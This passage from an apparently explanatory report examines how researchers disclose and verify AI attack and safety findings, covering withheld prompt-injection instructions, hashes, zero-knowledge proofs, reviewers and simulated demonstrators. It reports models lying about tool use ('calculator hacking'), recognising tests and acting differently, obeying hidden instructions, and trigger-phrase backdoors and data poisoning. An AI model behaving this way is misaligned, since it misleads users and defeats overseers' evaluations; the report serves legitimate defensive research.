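Finally, the tested models already have successors. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast and write that recent models score far better than those of a year ago. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, adds that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. An agent's failure in a conversion test is therefore only moderately good evidence that the agent can't do the conversion, and weaker evidence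 that its successor can't.

### What withholding buys

Withholding code can delay attackers, raise their costs or achieve nothing. The result depends mainly on how much the paper reveals.

| What the public can read | What withholding the code probably buys |
|---|---|
| The complete method, with prompts and settings | Almost nothing, because an agent can often rewrite the code for a few dollars |
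| The weakness, but not how to exploit it | Some delay and cost, and some attackers will fail |
| Only that the attack exists and how well it worked | A longer delay, until somebody finds the method again |
| The complete method, but not the expensive data or trained model it needs | The cost of producing these again |

Withholding information can delay an attacker very briefly. In one of Ullah and colleagues' cases, a flaw that crashes a program for reading database queries, the agents needed 9 minutes and $0.67 to rebuild the attack without the security advisory. With the repaired code also removed, leaving only the short description, they needed 20 minutes and $4.50 over two attempts, which is 11 minutes and $3.83 more.

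Delaying attackers is useful only if someone is working on a fix in the meantime. Otherwise, even a long delay only postpones the attacks. Pu and colleagues note that Linux security fixes often take dozens of days to reach the versions people use, and sometimes more than half a year. Delaying attackers by an afternoon would hardly help those users, but three months would protect many of them.

The cost of rebuilding an attack can matter for longer than the delay, because every new attacker has to pay it unless an earlier one shares the result. If an attack depends on a model that cost $200,000 in computing to train, withholding the weights stops most people from rebuilding it, even when the paper explains everything. An attack that depends on 200 lines of code costs almost nothing to rebuild, and the first person to rewrite them can post them online.

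The email group's attack depends on wording that takes a lot of work to find but that anyone can easily copy. Withholding the instructions could usefully delay someone trying to rebuild the attack, but only if they are left out of both the paper and the software. The group should therefore run its conversion test before submitting the final paper, while it can still remove the ten instructions from the appendix.

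## How can readers verify results when parts are withheld?

Readers lose most of the evidence for the email group's results if the group leaves its ten best instructions out of both the paper and the software. For example, the paper might report that a real assistant obeyed the best instruction in 37 of 50 tries. Readers couldn't check that figure by running the demonstrator, because it contains neither the instruction nor the assistant.

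Readers may want to confirm four separate things, and a demonstrator helps much more with some than with others.

| What the reader wants to confirm | How to check it | Does a demonstrator support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | Run it against the stub target | Yes |
| The statistics follow from the records | Recalculate them from the stored results | Yes, if the release includes those results |
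| The records are authentic | Compare them with evidence that the researchers could not have altered | Only partly |
| The experiment would give the same result again | Repeat it with the real model and the real attack | Usually not |

A result that passes one of these checks may still fail the others. The group could publish a spreadsheet of 37 successes and 13 failures, and anyone could confirm that the success rate is 74%, but somebody could have made up the entries. Even if every entry is genuine, the assistant's maker may have updated the model since, and a new test might produce only 5 successes in 50 attempts.

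### What *Fool's Gold* releases and withholds

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich trained models to give false answers, which he calls decoys, once an attacker has removed their refusals. His artifact policy divides the study's material into three groups.

| Public | For vetted researchers | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the training, the simulated attack and the evaluation | The full grading instructions | The decoys that the models learned from |
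| Settings for each model | Worked examples of dangerous procedures | The harmful answers that attacked models gave |
| Manifests, which are lists of the study's data and attack settings with their hashes | | The attacked and defended models |
| Numeric verdicts, scores and confidence intervals | | Attack settings that are not already public |

The public files let readers inspect the method and recalculate the statistics. Russinovich acknowledges that public code alone is not enough to reproduce the exact training runs or recheck the judgments about individual answers. The models are trained on the decoys, so the training cannot be repeated without them.

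A well-equipped laboratory could write its own decoys by following the paper, but it would have to produce the hazardous text again. If its defence then turned out weaker than the paper's, the laboratory could not easily tell whether the original result was wrong or its own decoys were worse. The experiment with the harmless marker should be easier to repeat.

Readers can use the numeric verdicts to confirm how many answers received a "fatal flaw" verdict, but not whether the verdicts were right. The specialist who rechecked a sample disagreed with the judging model on 28 of the 101 answers that were clear enough to decide. Readers with only the numbers could reproduce every average in the paper but couldn't detect these disagreements.

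According to the paper, the location of the public files had not been finalized, so readers may have to wait to run even these checks.

### Replaying stored records

Replay means recalculating results from stored records without running the model or the attack again. It works best when the records are harmless enough to publish in full.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied AI systems that help analysts work out what an unfamiliar program does. A malicious program can contain text that the AI mistakes for an instruction or evidence. In one test with 20 new programs and two models, the models proposed a planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 adversarial cases and in none of the 40 clean ones. All the programs were harmless and written for the study, so Santos-Grueiro could release them with the models' responses and the scoring code.

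By default, readers reproduce the results with a replay that needs no network connection or model provider account. It verifies an archive of 11,520 responses from an exploratory study, rescores all 528 responses from the later test, and rebuilds the results of a third study from 688 stored calls. The scoring program follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model as a judge, so every reader should get the same numbers. This check is deeper than the one *Fool's Gold* allows, because readers can read a response and judge whether its score is right.

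Santos-Grueiro keeps new model calls separate from the replay because models, content filters and tools change. This is sensible because a different number in the replay means something is wrong with the code or the files, while a new call may give a different answer only because the provider has updated the model.

The release leaves out the raw "envelopes", the information a provider sends with each response. This protects private account details, but it also removes some of the evidence of which model wrote each response. A successful replay doesn't show whether somebody edited the responses before storing them.

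Repeating an experiment can also recreate its hazard. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) trained models that steer a counselling conversation towards an attacker's goal after the user says a trigger phrase. They kept all their experiments offline and deployed none of the attacked models. Anyone who repeats the training will have such a model too, and will need to be equally careful with it.

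### Hashes and commitments

A hash can show that a withheld file has not changed. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common hashing method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Publishing the hash of a secret file is called a commitment. In the invented example, the email group could use one as follows:

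1. On 1 March, the group saves the results of its 50 tries in a file and publishes the file's hash on a public archive that records the date.
2. It keeps the file private while the assistant's maker fixes the problem.
3. On 1 September, it publishes the file.
4. A reader calculates the file's hash and finds that it matches the one from March.

The reader now knows that this exact file existed on 1 March and that nobody has changed it since. But the hash would also match if the group had made up all 50 results that morning, so it doesn't show that the file's contents are true.

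If the file contained only the number of successes, a reader could work it out from the hash by trying all 51 possible numbers. The group can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, then revealing the string later with the rest of the file.

A dishonest group could also commit to ten versions of its results and later reveal only the most flattering one. A commitment is therefore more convincing when the group has to account for every hash it has published.

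### Anthropic's ledger of unpatched flaws

Anthropic publishes hashes as commitments for security flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. Its disclosure dashboard listed 7,349 hashes as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). It had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for only 629, so publishing all the details would have put many users at risk.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a public ledger of hashes. Each hash is computed from a document that describes one flaw, including its location, its severity and the steps for reproducing it. At first, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after telling the software's maintainers about the flaw. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic normally publishes the document, and anyone can check it against the hash. The document contains only a hash of the program that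 demonstrates the flaw, so Anthropic can publish the description without publishing a working attack.

Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger. If it withdraws a finding or discovers a duplicate, it marks the entry instead. This makes it harder to hide mistakes or reveal only the successes.

The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated the hash or first listed it. A reader who needs a reliable date can use the date of an independent copy of the ledger, such as one in a web archive.

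Outsiders also can't tell from the hashes whether the flaws are real or different from one another. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in its November update, mainly because many of the reported findings were duplicates. Outsiders could not have found these duplicates by comparing hashes, because two descriptions of the same flaw have different hashes.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret file has a particular property without revealing the file. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. The proof shows that the program ran and produced 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

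In March 2026, Google used this kind of proof to disclose a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures many cryptocurrencies. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the aim was to let third parties verify the claim without leaking details of the attack. Google withheld the circuit, a sequence of operations that carries out one important step of the attack.

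*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the paper that announced the result, and Trail of Bits describe how the proof works:

1. A public program takes the secret circuit as its input.
2. The program runs the circuit on about 9,000 random inputs and stops if it gives a wrong answer.
3. The program counts the operations and the qubits, which are the quantum equivalent of bits, and checks that they are within the limits Google announced.
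4. Another tool produces a proof that the program finished successfully. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

The proof supports only the claim that Google had a circuit of a certain size that gives correct answers on most inputs. Google also estimated that an early quantum computer could break a key in as little as nine minutes. That estimate depends on assumptions about the hardware, which the proof doesn't verify.

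In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, Marin Ivezic called Google's proof "arguably" stronger than traditional peer review for this type of claim. About two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a forged proof that Google's original checking code accepted. The forgery purportedly showed that a circuit could work without Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that this is impossible because a circuit without these gates could not do the required computation.

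The flaw was in the program that inspected the circuit, not in the mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs. Outsiders could find it because Google had published the code. Google has fixed it, and Trail of Bits says that Google's scientific claims are unaffected. Readers still have to trust that the inspecting program checks the right things. Computer-checked mathematical proofs have a similar weakness. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, warns that they depend heavily on the theorem's wording, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert.

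The secret did not last long either. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that needed similar resources about two months after the proof. Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from earlier papers by Gidney's team. Bischoff says the secret lasted only a few days, but Gidney found the original improvement and is probably the better source.

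Gidney now favours open publication and gives three reasons:

- Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find.
- The announcement tells criminals and governments whom to coerce.

These are good objections to announcing a secret result, but most of them would apply equally to an announcement with no proof at all.

For most demonstrators, a zero-knowledge proof would not add much. The email group could prove that its scoring program reports 37 successes when run on a secret file of 50 results, but it would still have to convince readers that the results came from a real assistant. Proving that would involve proving every step of the assistant's calculations, which the group can't do for a commercial model because it has no access to the weights. Even with an open-weight model, the proof would probably take too much computation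 to be practical. Trail of Bits notes that these proofs already take a lot of computation for ordinary programs, and a large language model does far more calculation.

### Outside reviewers

An outside reviewer can examine the withheld material. Green points out that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, because the researchers can send others the code to run. With a demonstrator, the public can't run the complete attack, but one trusted reviewer still can.

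For the email group, a review could go like this:

1. The group publishes the hash of every withheld file along with the demonstrator.
2. The reviewer receives the files and checks them against the hashes, which prevents the group from preparing a special set for the review.
3. The reviewer picks records at random and compares them with evidence outside the group's control, such as the email provider's logs.
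4. The reviewer sends the best instruction to an assistant connected to a test mailbox, and counts how often it works.
5. The reviewer publishes a short signed statement, which names the files and software versions, gives the results and discloses any connection to the group.

The reviewer can check a random sample instead of every record. If the group had invented 5% of its 1,000 records, a random sample of 60 would include at least one invented record about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If it had invented only 1%, the chance would fall to about 45%. These figures assume that the reviewer can recognize an invented record, which is why the outside evidence matters.

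Anthropic's hashes can't show whether the flaws Claude reports are real, so six outside security firms reproduce the flaws and decide. By November 2026, they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic chose the firms, but their review is still a much better check than its own opinion. Anthropic reported another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without this review, and warns that these may include false alarms.

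Suitable reviewers for hazardous material can be hard to find. The specialist who rechecked *Fool's Gold* had access to text that the public cannot see. But according to the paper's ethics appendix, an author did the blinded rating, and outside labelling was still awaiting consultation with an ethics board. If the recheck and the blinded rating were the same audit, the specialist was an author, and the recheck was a useful second opinion but not an independent one.

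Rechecking verdicts with another language model is not easy. Russinovich twice tried this with Claude models, but they judged only 64% and 42% of the answers because Anthropic's safety system blocked the rest. An OpenAI model judged 84%, but the original judge was also an OpenAI model, so the two may make the same mistakes.

Sometimes readers have no way to check a result. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and the statement includes no hash or proof. They say they told the US government, which referred to the discoveries in its own announcement. Publishing a hash of each technical report would have taken almost no effort and would have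 let the companies show later what they knew by that date.

A group that could review such cases may already exist. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported the launch of the Cryptography Incident Review Group in late November. Its 21 members, including Green, offer to review advances in code-breaking and advise on how to disclose them. The group's website doesn't mention access to the two companies' findings. If the members had access, they could tell the public whether the weaknesses are real, which a hash could not do.

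## What can a demonstrator show about a real system?

Readers can confirm that every result in a release is genuine and still conclude too much from it. When the invented email demonstrator reports "instruction followed", a short script has obeyed a sentence it was programmed to obey. This is no evidence that a commercial assistant would do the same.

The table separates four claims that are easy to confuse, from the weakest to the strongest.

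| Claim | Evidence it needs | What an offline demonstrator contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The software works | A run that gives the expected result, and a control run that doesn't | All of it |
| The mechanism is possible | One reproduced case that the researchers didn't simply program in | Sometimes all of it |
| It occurs in a particular real system | A test of that system, in the version and settings people use | Usually only the method |
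| It occurs at a particular rate | Many independent cases that resemble real use | Usually only the code for counting |

Even the weakest claim needs checking. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that tests of AI agents usually report only pass or fail, and that shortcuts and faults in the test can raise or lower the score. Similarly, a bug could write a marker to the log on every run, so a demonstrator needs at least one case that should produce no marker.

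One good example is enough to show that something is possible. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a ratio. If a procedure wrongly reports a harmful output with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce that output by 1/ε. With a false-alarm probability of 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold. A test that finds no harmful output hardly changes the odds, because a model that produces the output very rarely would usually pass too.

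Researchers normally have to test a particular system to show that it has the weakness. The satellite-security capsule is a partial exception because its target is a real copy of Erlang/OTP. Every unmodified copy of version 27.3.2 has the same flaw, so a successful attack in the lab is good evidence about other servers running that version, although a firewall might protect them. Commercial AI services are different because their makers can change the model, its instructions or its filters at any time, and researchers can't put a copy in the package.

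Estimating a failure rate takes far more evidence. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 299 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. The same formula gives about 3,000 trials for 1 in 1,000 and about 300,000 for 1 in 100,000. Kaur examined eight test suites and found them large enough for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

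A single failure is convincing evidence that a system can fail, but weak evidence of how often it does. If one of 520 prompts produces harm, the odds that the true rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% rise by a factor of only 1.54. The result applies to real use only if the prompts resemble real use and passing them reflects more than having learned to pass that test.

### When safe and harmful systems leave the same record

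More output from a demonstrator can't show whether the real system is safe if the output would be the same either way. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) prove a theorem about this problem for audits of AI agents. In their setting, a rule uses only a record collected beforehand and outputs one of three decisions about an update to an agent: deploy it, hold it back or abstain.

Suppose a safe world and a harmful world produce the same record, or at least the same probabilities for every possible record. The theorem states that if a rule abstains with probability r, it makes the wrong decision in at least one of the two worlds with probability at least (1 − r)/2. The proof is short:

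1. The rule receives the same information in both worlds. It may also use random numbers, but these have the same distribution in both. It therefore deploys with some probability p in both worlds, holds with probability q in both, and abstains with probability r in both.
2. Deploying is the mistake in the harmful world, so the rule's error probability there is p. Holding is the mistake in the safe world, so its error probability there is q.
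3. The three probabilities add up to 1, so p + q = 1 − r. Two numbers with that sum cannot both be smaller than (1 − r)/2.

A rule that abstains 20% of the time therefore has an error probability of at least 40% in one of the worlds. If the rule never abstains, the minimum is 50%, and if it also uses no random numbers, it is certain to be wrong in one of the worlds. The only way to avoid all errors is to abstain every time. Behera and Payal acknowledge that the underlying idea is standard in statistics, and present their contribution as a way to test it with working software.

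Their example is a hospital that tests a rule for giving on-call clinicians a temporary token to export records. The audit shows approved requests, completed tasks and no violations. In the safe world, every token expires before the next shift. In the harmful world, a separate program renews some of the tokens, and a later change sends more records from a small group of patients through those open sessions. The audit covers neither the renewal program nor the later change, so it looks the same in both worlds.

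Behera and Payal built 272 matched pairs of simulated cases, each with a safe and a harmful version, in three settings: permission to access data, scheduling, and shared servers. Each pair ran for 50 rounds, which gave 13,600 public inputs, all byte-for-byte identical in the two versions. Nine decision rules, from "always hold" to more elaborate statistical procedures, made the same decisions in both versions of every pair.

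This result was guaranteed, because the software rejected any pair whose public records differed. The test confirms that no hidden information leaked to the rules, but it doesn't show how often such pairs occur in practice or that the nine rules are bad in general. The 272 pairs are also less varied than their number suggests, because all 100 data-access pairs share one audit pattern.

Evidence from after deployment did distinguish safe cases from harmful ones. Behera and Payal gave a monitoring program simulated reports of whether harm had occurred in each affected group. After 1,000 reports, it had approved none of the 272 safe cases. By 5,000, it had approved all of them and held back all the harmful ones. In a harder test with 18 combinations of conditions, only four met the standard for reliable decisions within 20,000 reports. The monitor took longest when the affected group was rare,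 the harm rate was close to the limit, or some reports were missing.

Behera and Payal don't discuss demonstrators, so applying the theorem to demonstrators is an inference. It seems to apply directly when the target is a script. The email demonstrator contains no commercial assistant, so it prints the same report whether a real one obeys hidden instructions or ignores them. Judging a real assistant from that report alone has the same limitation as using the nine rules.

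Readers usually have other information. They may have read the paper, or know that most assistants of a certain type have this weakness, and can use that to make a sensible judgment about a real system. The demonstrator adds nothing to that judgment. If the researchers copied the script's behaviour from tests of a real assistant, those tests are the evidence, and the release should include their records.

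The theorem covers only records that are exactly alike, but a demonstrator can also be slightly informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack works on a small open-weight model in 80% of cases where the commercial assistant is vulnerable and in 60% of cases where it isn't. A success on the small model then raises the odds that the commercial assistant is vulnerable by a third (80/60). Kaur points out that, in general, the gap between two such percentages determines how strong the evidence is. An attack that works equally often in both cases gives no evidence, even if it works 90% of the time.

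### A hundred replays are one observation

Suppose a release includes a recording of one successful attack on a real assistant. A user who replays it a hundred times will see a hundred successes but still have only one observation of the assistant. The replays show only that the playback software is reliable. The same applies to Maiorano's ten repetitions against scripted servers.

Counting such results separately is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a wireless network experiment that measures a million data packets. If all the packets came from one run, with one network layout and one random seed, the researchers have only one independent result.

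If a hundred independent attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%. Replaying one failed attack a hundred times still gives only one independent result, so at the same confidence level the upper limit is 95%.

Survey researchers use a formula called the design effect for cases between these extremes, as *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, explains:

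design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of observations in each group, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for independent observations to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. A hundred replays of one recording (ρ = 1) have a design effect of 100 and count as one observation, while a hundred independent runs (ρ = 0) have a design effect of 1 and count as a hundred.

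Running a real model again on the same task falls between the two. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For a typical model, the correlation between runs on the same problem (ρ) was 0.74, so its 495 runs with one prompt gave only about as much evidence about new problems as 125 independent runs would.

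Even unlimited runs of the same problems would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times to measure the variation, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Their figures come from a single benchmark with the models set to give fairly consistent answers, so repetition may be more useful elsewhere.

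Whether runs are independent also depends on the claim. Fifty tries with the email group's best instruction are a reasonable sample for estimating how often that instruction works on that assistant, but they count as little more than one observation about hidden instructions in general, because others might work much better or worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) deals with this by treating a prompt, its paraphrases and every reply to them as one unit. Counting the replies separately would have inflated one of its sample sizes more than a hundredfold.

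### How well do imitations predict real behaviour?

A more realistic imitation should support stronger claims, and a few researchers have checked their imitations against reality. An early example is ToolEmu, a 2024 system in which a language model simulates an AI agent's tools so that the agent can make mistakes without affecting anything real. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified held up as real-world risks.

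Reviewers rejected 31.2% of the failures that ToolEmu reported, which was a promising result for its time. But this figure covers only false alarms, not the real failures ToolEmu missed, which matter more to someone who wants to rely on a passing result. The reviewers also judged whether each failure was plausible, without seeing it happen in a real system.

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared passes in a simulator with results on real devices. A program switched lights on or off in a smart-home simulator, then repeated the tasks in a real home, where a camera recorded the lights. All 240 trials passed in the simulator. The camera showed that in 42 of them, the real light had not yet changed when the program checked it, a fraction of a second after the command. The light was in the right state a little later in all 240 trials.

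The simulator was right about whether the light would end up off, but sometimes wrong about whether it was off at the moment of checking. A brief delay is harmless with a lamp but could matter with a heater. The researchers also tried a second simulator, which agreed with the first in every case where both could give a result. However, a second simulator doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the first.

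*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) separates two problems: simulated users may behave differently from real ones, and automatic scoring may disagree with real users about whether the task succeeded. A demonstrator can have both problems, because its stub may be easier to fool than a real assistant, and its marker may count a result as a success even if it would be useless to a real attacker.

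Different imitations of the same risk can produce opposite results. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks. Two of these, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed all of the hidden instructions on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. The researchers attribute the AgentDojo result to capable agents following every instruction they find, but this doesn't explain the zeros on InjecAgent. A scoring problem seems possible. Either way, someone who had seen only one of the two benchmarks would have been badly misled about these models.

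Li and colleagues also found that 34 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they reviewed use simplified sandboxes, and only one uses a live environment. Measured rates of unsafe behaviour tend to be higher in more realistic tests. In one test that runs agents in containers with real tools, they behaved unsafely in 50–86% of cases, compared with 23.9% for the safest agent in ToolEmu. The tasks and models differed, so this is only weak evidence that simple imitations make agents look safer than they are.

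### OpenAI's forecasts for the GPT-5 series

The best evidence on predicting rates comes from OpenAI, which had both the real models and real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their method works as follows:

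1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and to count the known kinds. The study tracked 20, such as hateful content and lying about the use of a tool.
4. Treat the rates as forecasts, and compare them with the rates in real conversations after release.

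The forecasts were good at predicting large changes. For types of prohibited content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused problems before, got 7 of 13 right. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried a much simpler method, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and it did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. However, nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much.

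The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Differences between the simulated and real environments seem to have caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, Williams and colleagues estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

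The team registered a set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. After the release, they improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, both of which had made the simulation look better. This openness makes the study more credible, but a forecast made fully before release would be a stronger test.

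OpenAI's calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21 because its copy of the surrounding software was imperfect, even though OpenAI used the actual model and recent user conversations. A demonstrator that also replaces the model and the users gives no basis for estimating how often a behavior occurs in a real system.

Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough estimate. Researchers could run the same procedure offline on an open-weight model, because the real model is available to everyone. They would still miss rare events, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

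### Models often recognise a test

Some demonstrators include a real language model and replace only its surroundings. The model may notice that the surroundings are fake. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

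In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the same ability in 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model had the highest score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity.

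Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted and acting on it. The evidence on whether models behave differently is mixed:

- *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The study found no consistent influence on outcomes, however. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be the correct answer, guessed that the test probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.
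- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that changed the model's written reasoning directly. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often the model took covert actions. In another, with open-weight models, the same kind of change had little or no effect on their answers.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it turned out to be separate abilities.

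The experiments that change the model's reasoning are better evidence than the figures from *SayDo*, where the episodes that look most like tests may also have the most obvious hazards. Together they suggest that the effect is real in some models and small in others. This already causes practical problems. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable.

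A model in a demonstrator may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. Neither result is conclusive evidence of how it would behave in a real system.

Safety measures can make it easier for a model to recognise a demonstration. Addresses ending in ".example" and a marker called "DEMO-MARKER" make it obvious to a capable model that nothing is real. Researchers should keep the reserved addresses, but they can avoid unnecessary clues, check how easily the model recognises the setup, and publish the result. A scripted stub doesn't have this problem because it can't recognise anything.

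### When can a simple model reveal a mechanism?

Simple systems can often be the best way to find out how something works. Researchers can change one part at a time and see what happens, which is difficult in a commercial product. A demonstrator might therefore explain a weakness even though it can't show how common that weakness is.

This is true if the effect comes from the demonstrator's parts rather than from a rule someone wrote to produce it. The scripted email assistant fails this test because its only rule is to obey one sentence. It can illustrate a mechanism researchers have already found, which is useful for teaching, but it can't reveal a new one. The marker experiment in *Fool's Gold* passes because its effect came from a real language model and a real attack.

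Sometimes researchers deliberately train the effect into a real model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The experiment shows that such behaviour is possible and that researchers can sometimes counteract it, but not that models develop it without that training.

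A demonstrator can show something about a real system only if it also shares the parts that produce the effect. The smart-home study is the best example. Zhan and colleagues ran their tests in an office and a second home, and in 200 trials the software never reported the wrong state and the device never ended up in one. They attribute this to the software at both sites, which reports that a device has changed only after the device confirms it. Someone who knows this can check how a third building's software reports changes and make a reasonable prediction before running any trials there.

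The prediction would cover only that mechanism. The cameras at the two new sites were too slow to check for the split-second delays seen in the first home, and the researchers say their results don't show how common such failures are elsewhere. A real system may also have an extra component that blocks the effect, such as a mail filter that deletes white text before the assistant sees it.

A mechanism found in a demonstrator is therefore a good reason to test the real system. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests agents in simulated environments, proposes testing in stages. Researchers would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulation, then move selected cases to isolated copies of real applications, and finally run limited trials in real workflows, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences. An offline demonstrator can include the simulated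 tool failures, but researchers must still test a particular commercial assistant to find out whether it has the weakness.

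## When is full release, restricted access or a private demonstration the better choice?

A company has to use a real attack to test whether its own email assistant obeys hidden instructions, and a demonstrator doesn't contain one. Researchers who have built such an attack can publish it, restrict access to it, demonstrate it privately or withhold it. Researchers and AI companies have recently tried all four, some for better reasons than others.

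### Publishing the attack because defenders need it

Full release makes the most sense when many separate people are at risk and each has to run the attack on their own system. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case, OpenClaw and similar AI agents that run on a user's own computer and can read files, send email and use other accounts. The researchers promise to release their testing framework, every attack they used and instructions for setting up the agents. They include the attacks because other people can use them to check whether an agent is secure, and they judge that this benefit outweighs the risk of misuse. They add that the attack methods were already known and that they reported the specific weaknesses to the developers of all four agents they tested.

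A demonstrator with a scripted agent would be of little use to these defenders. Whether an attack works depends on the agent's version and settings, so owners have to test the agent they use.

Releasing the test suite seems right, because it adds little to what the paper already reveals. It does give attackers more than a general method, since they don't have to find out which attacks work on OpenClaw, a popular product with over 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026. But most of the attacks are ordinary requests, such as asking the agent to change its own settings, and the paper describes each one in a line or two, so anyone could retype them. An attacker must also be able to message the agent already, or get a malicious add-on installed, and the tests don't seem to help much with either.

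The timing is less satisfactory because the paper is already public, but the researchers will provide the tests only after a venue accepts it. Until then, attackers can read the descriptions, but owners have no convenient way to test their agents.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a harder case to make, because none of the data filters they tried reliably stopped their attack. The attack poisons training data. A language model is told to love a certain person, country or religion, and then answers thousands of ordinary questions. Filters delete every answer that seems to refer to its target, but another model trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference.

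The researchers released the code for making such data, four poisoned datasets and a classifier trained to recognise them. They give three reasons:

- The paper itself is the main disclosure of the attack.
- Defenders benefit from reproducing both the attack and the failure of the defences.
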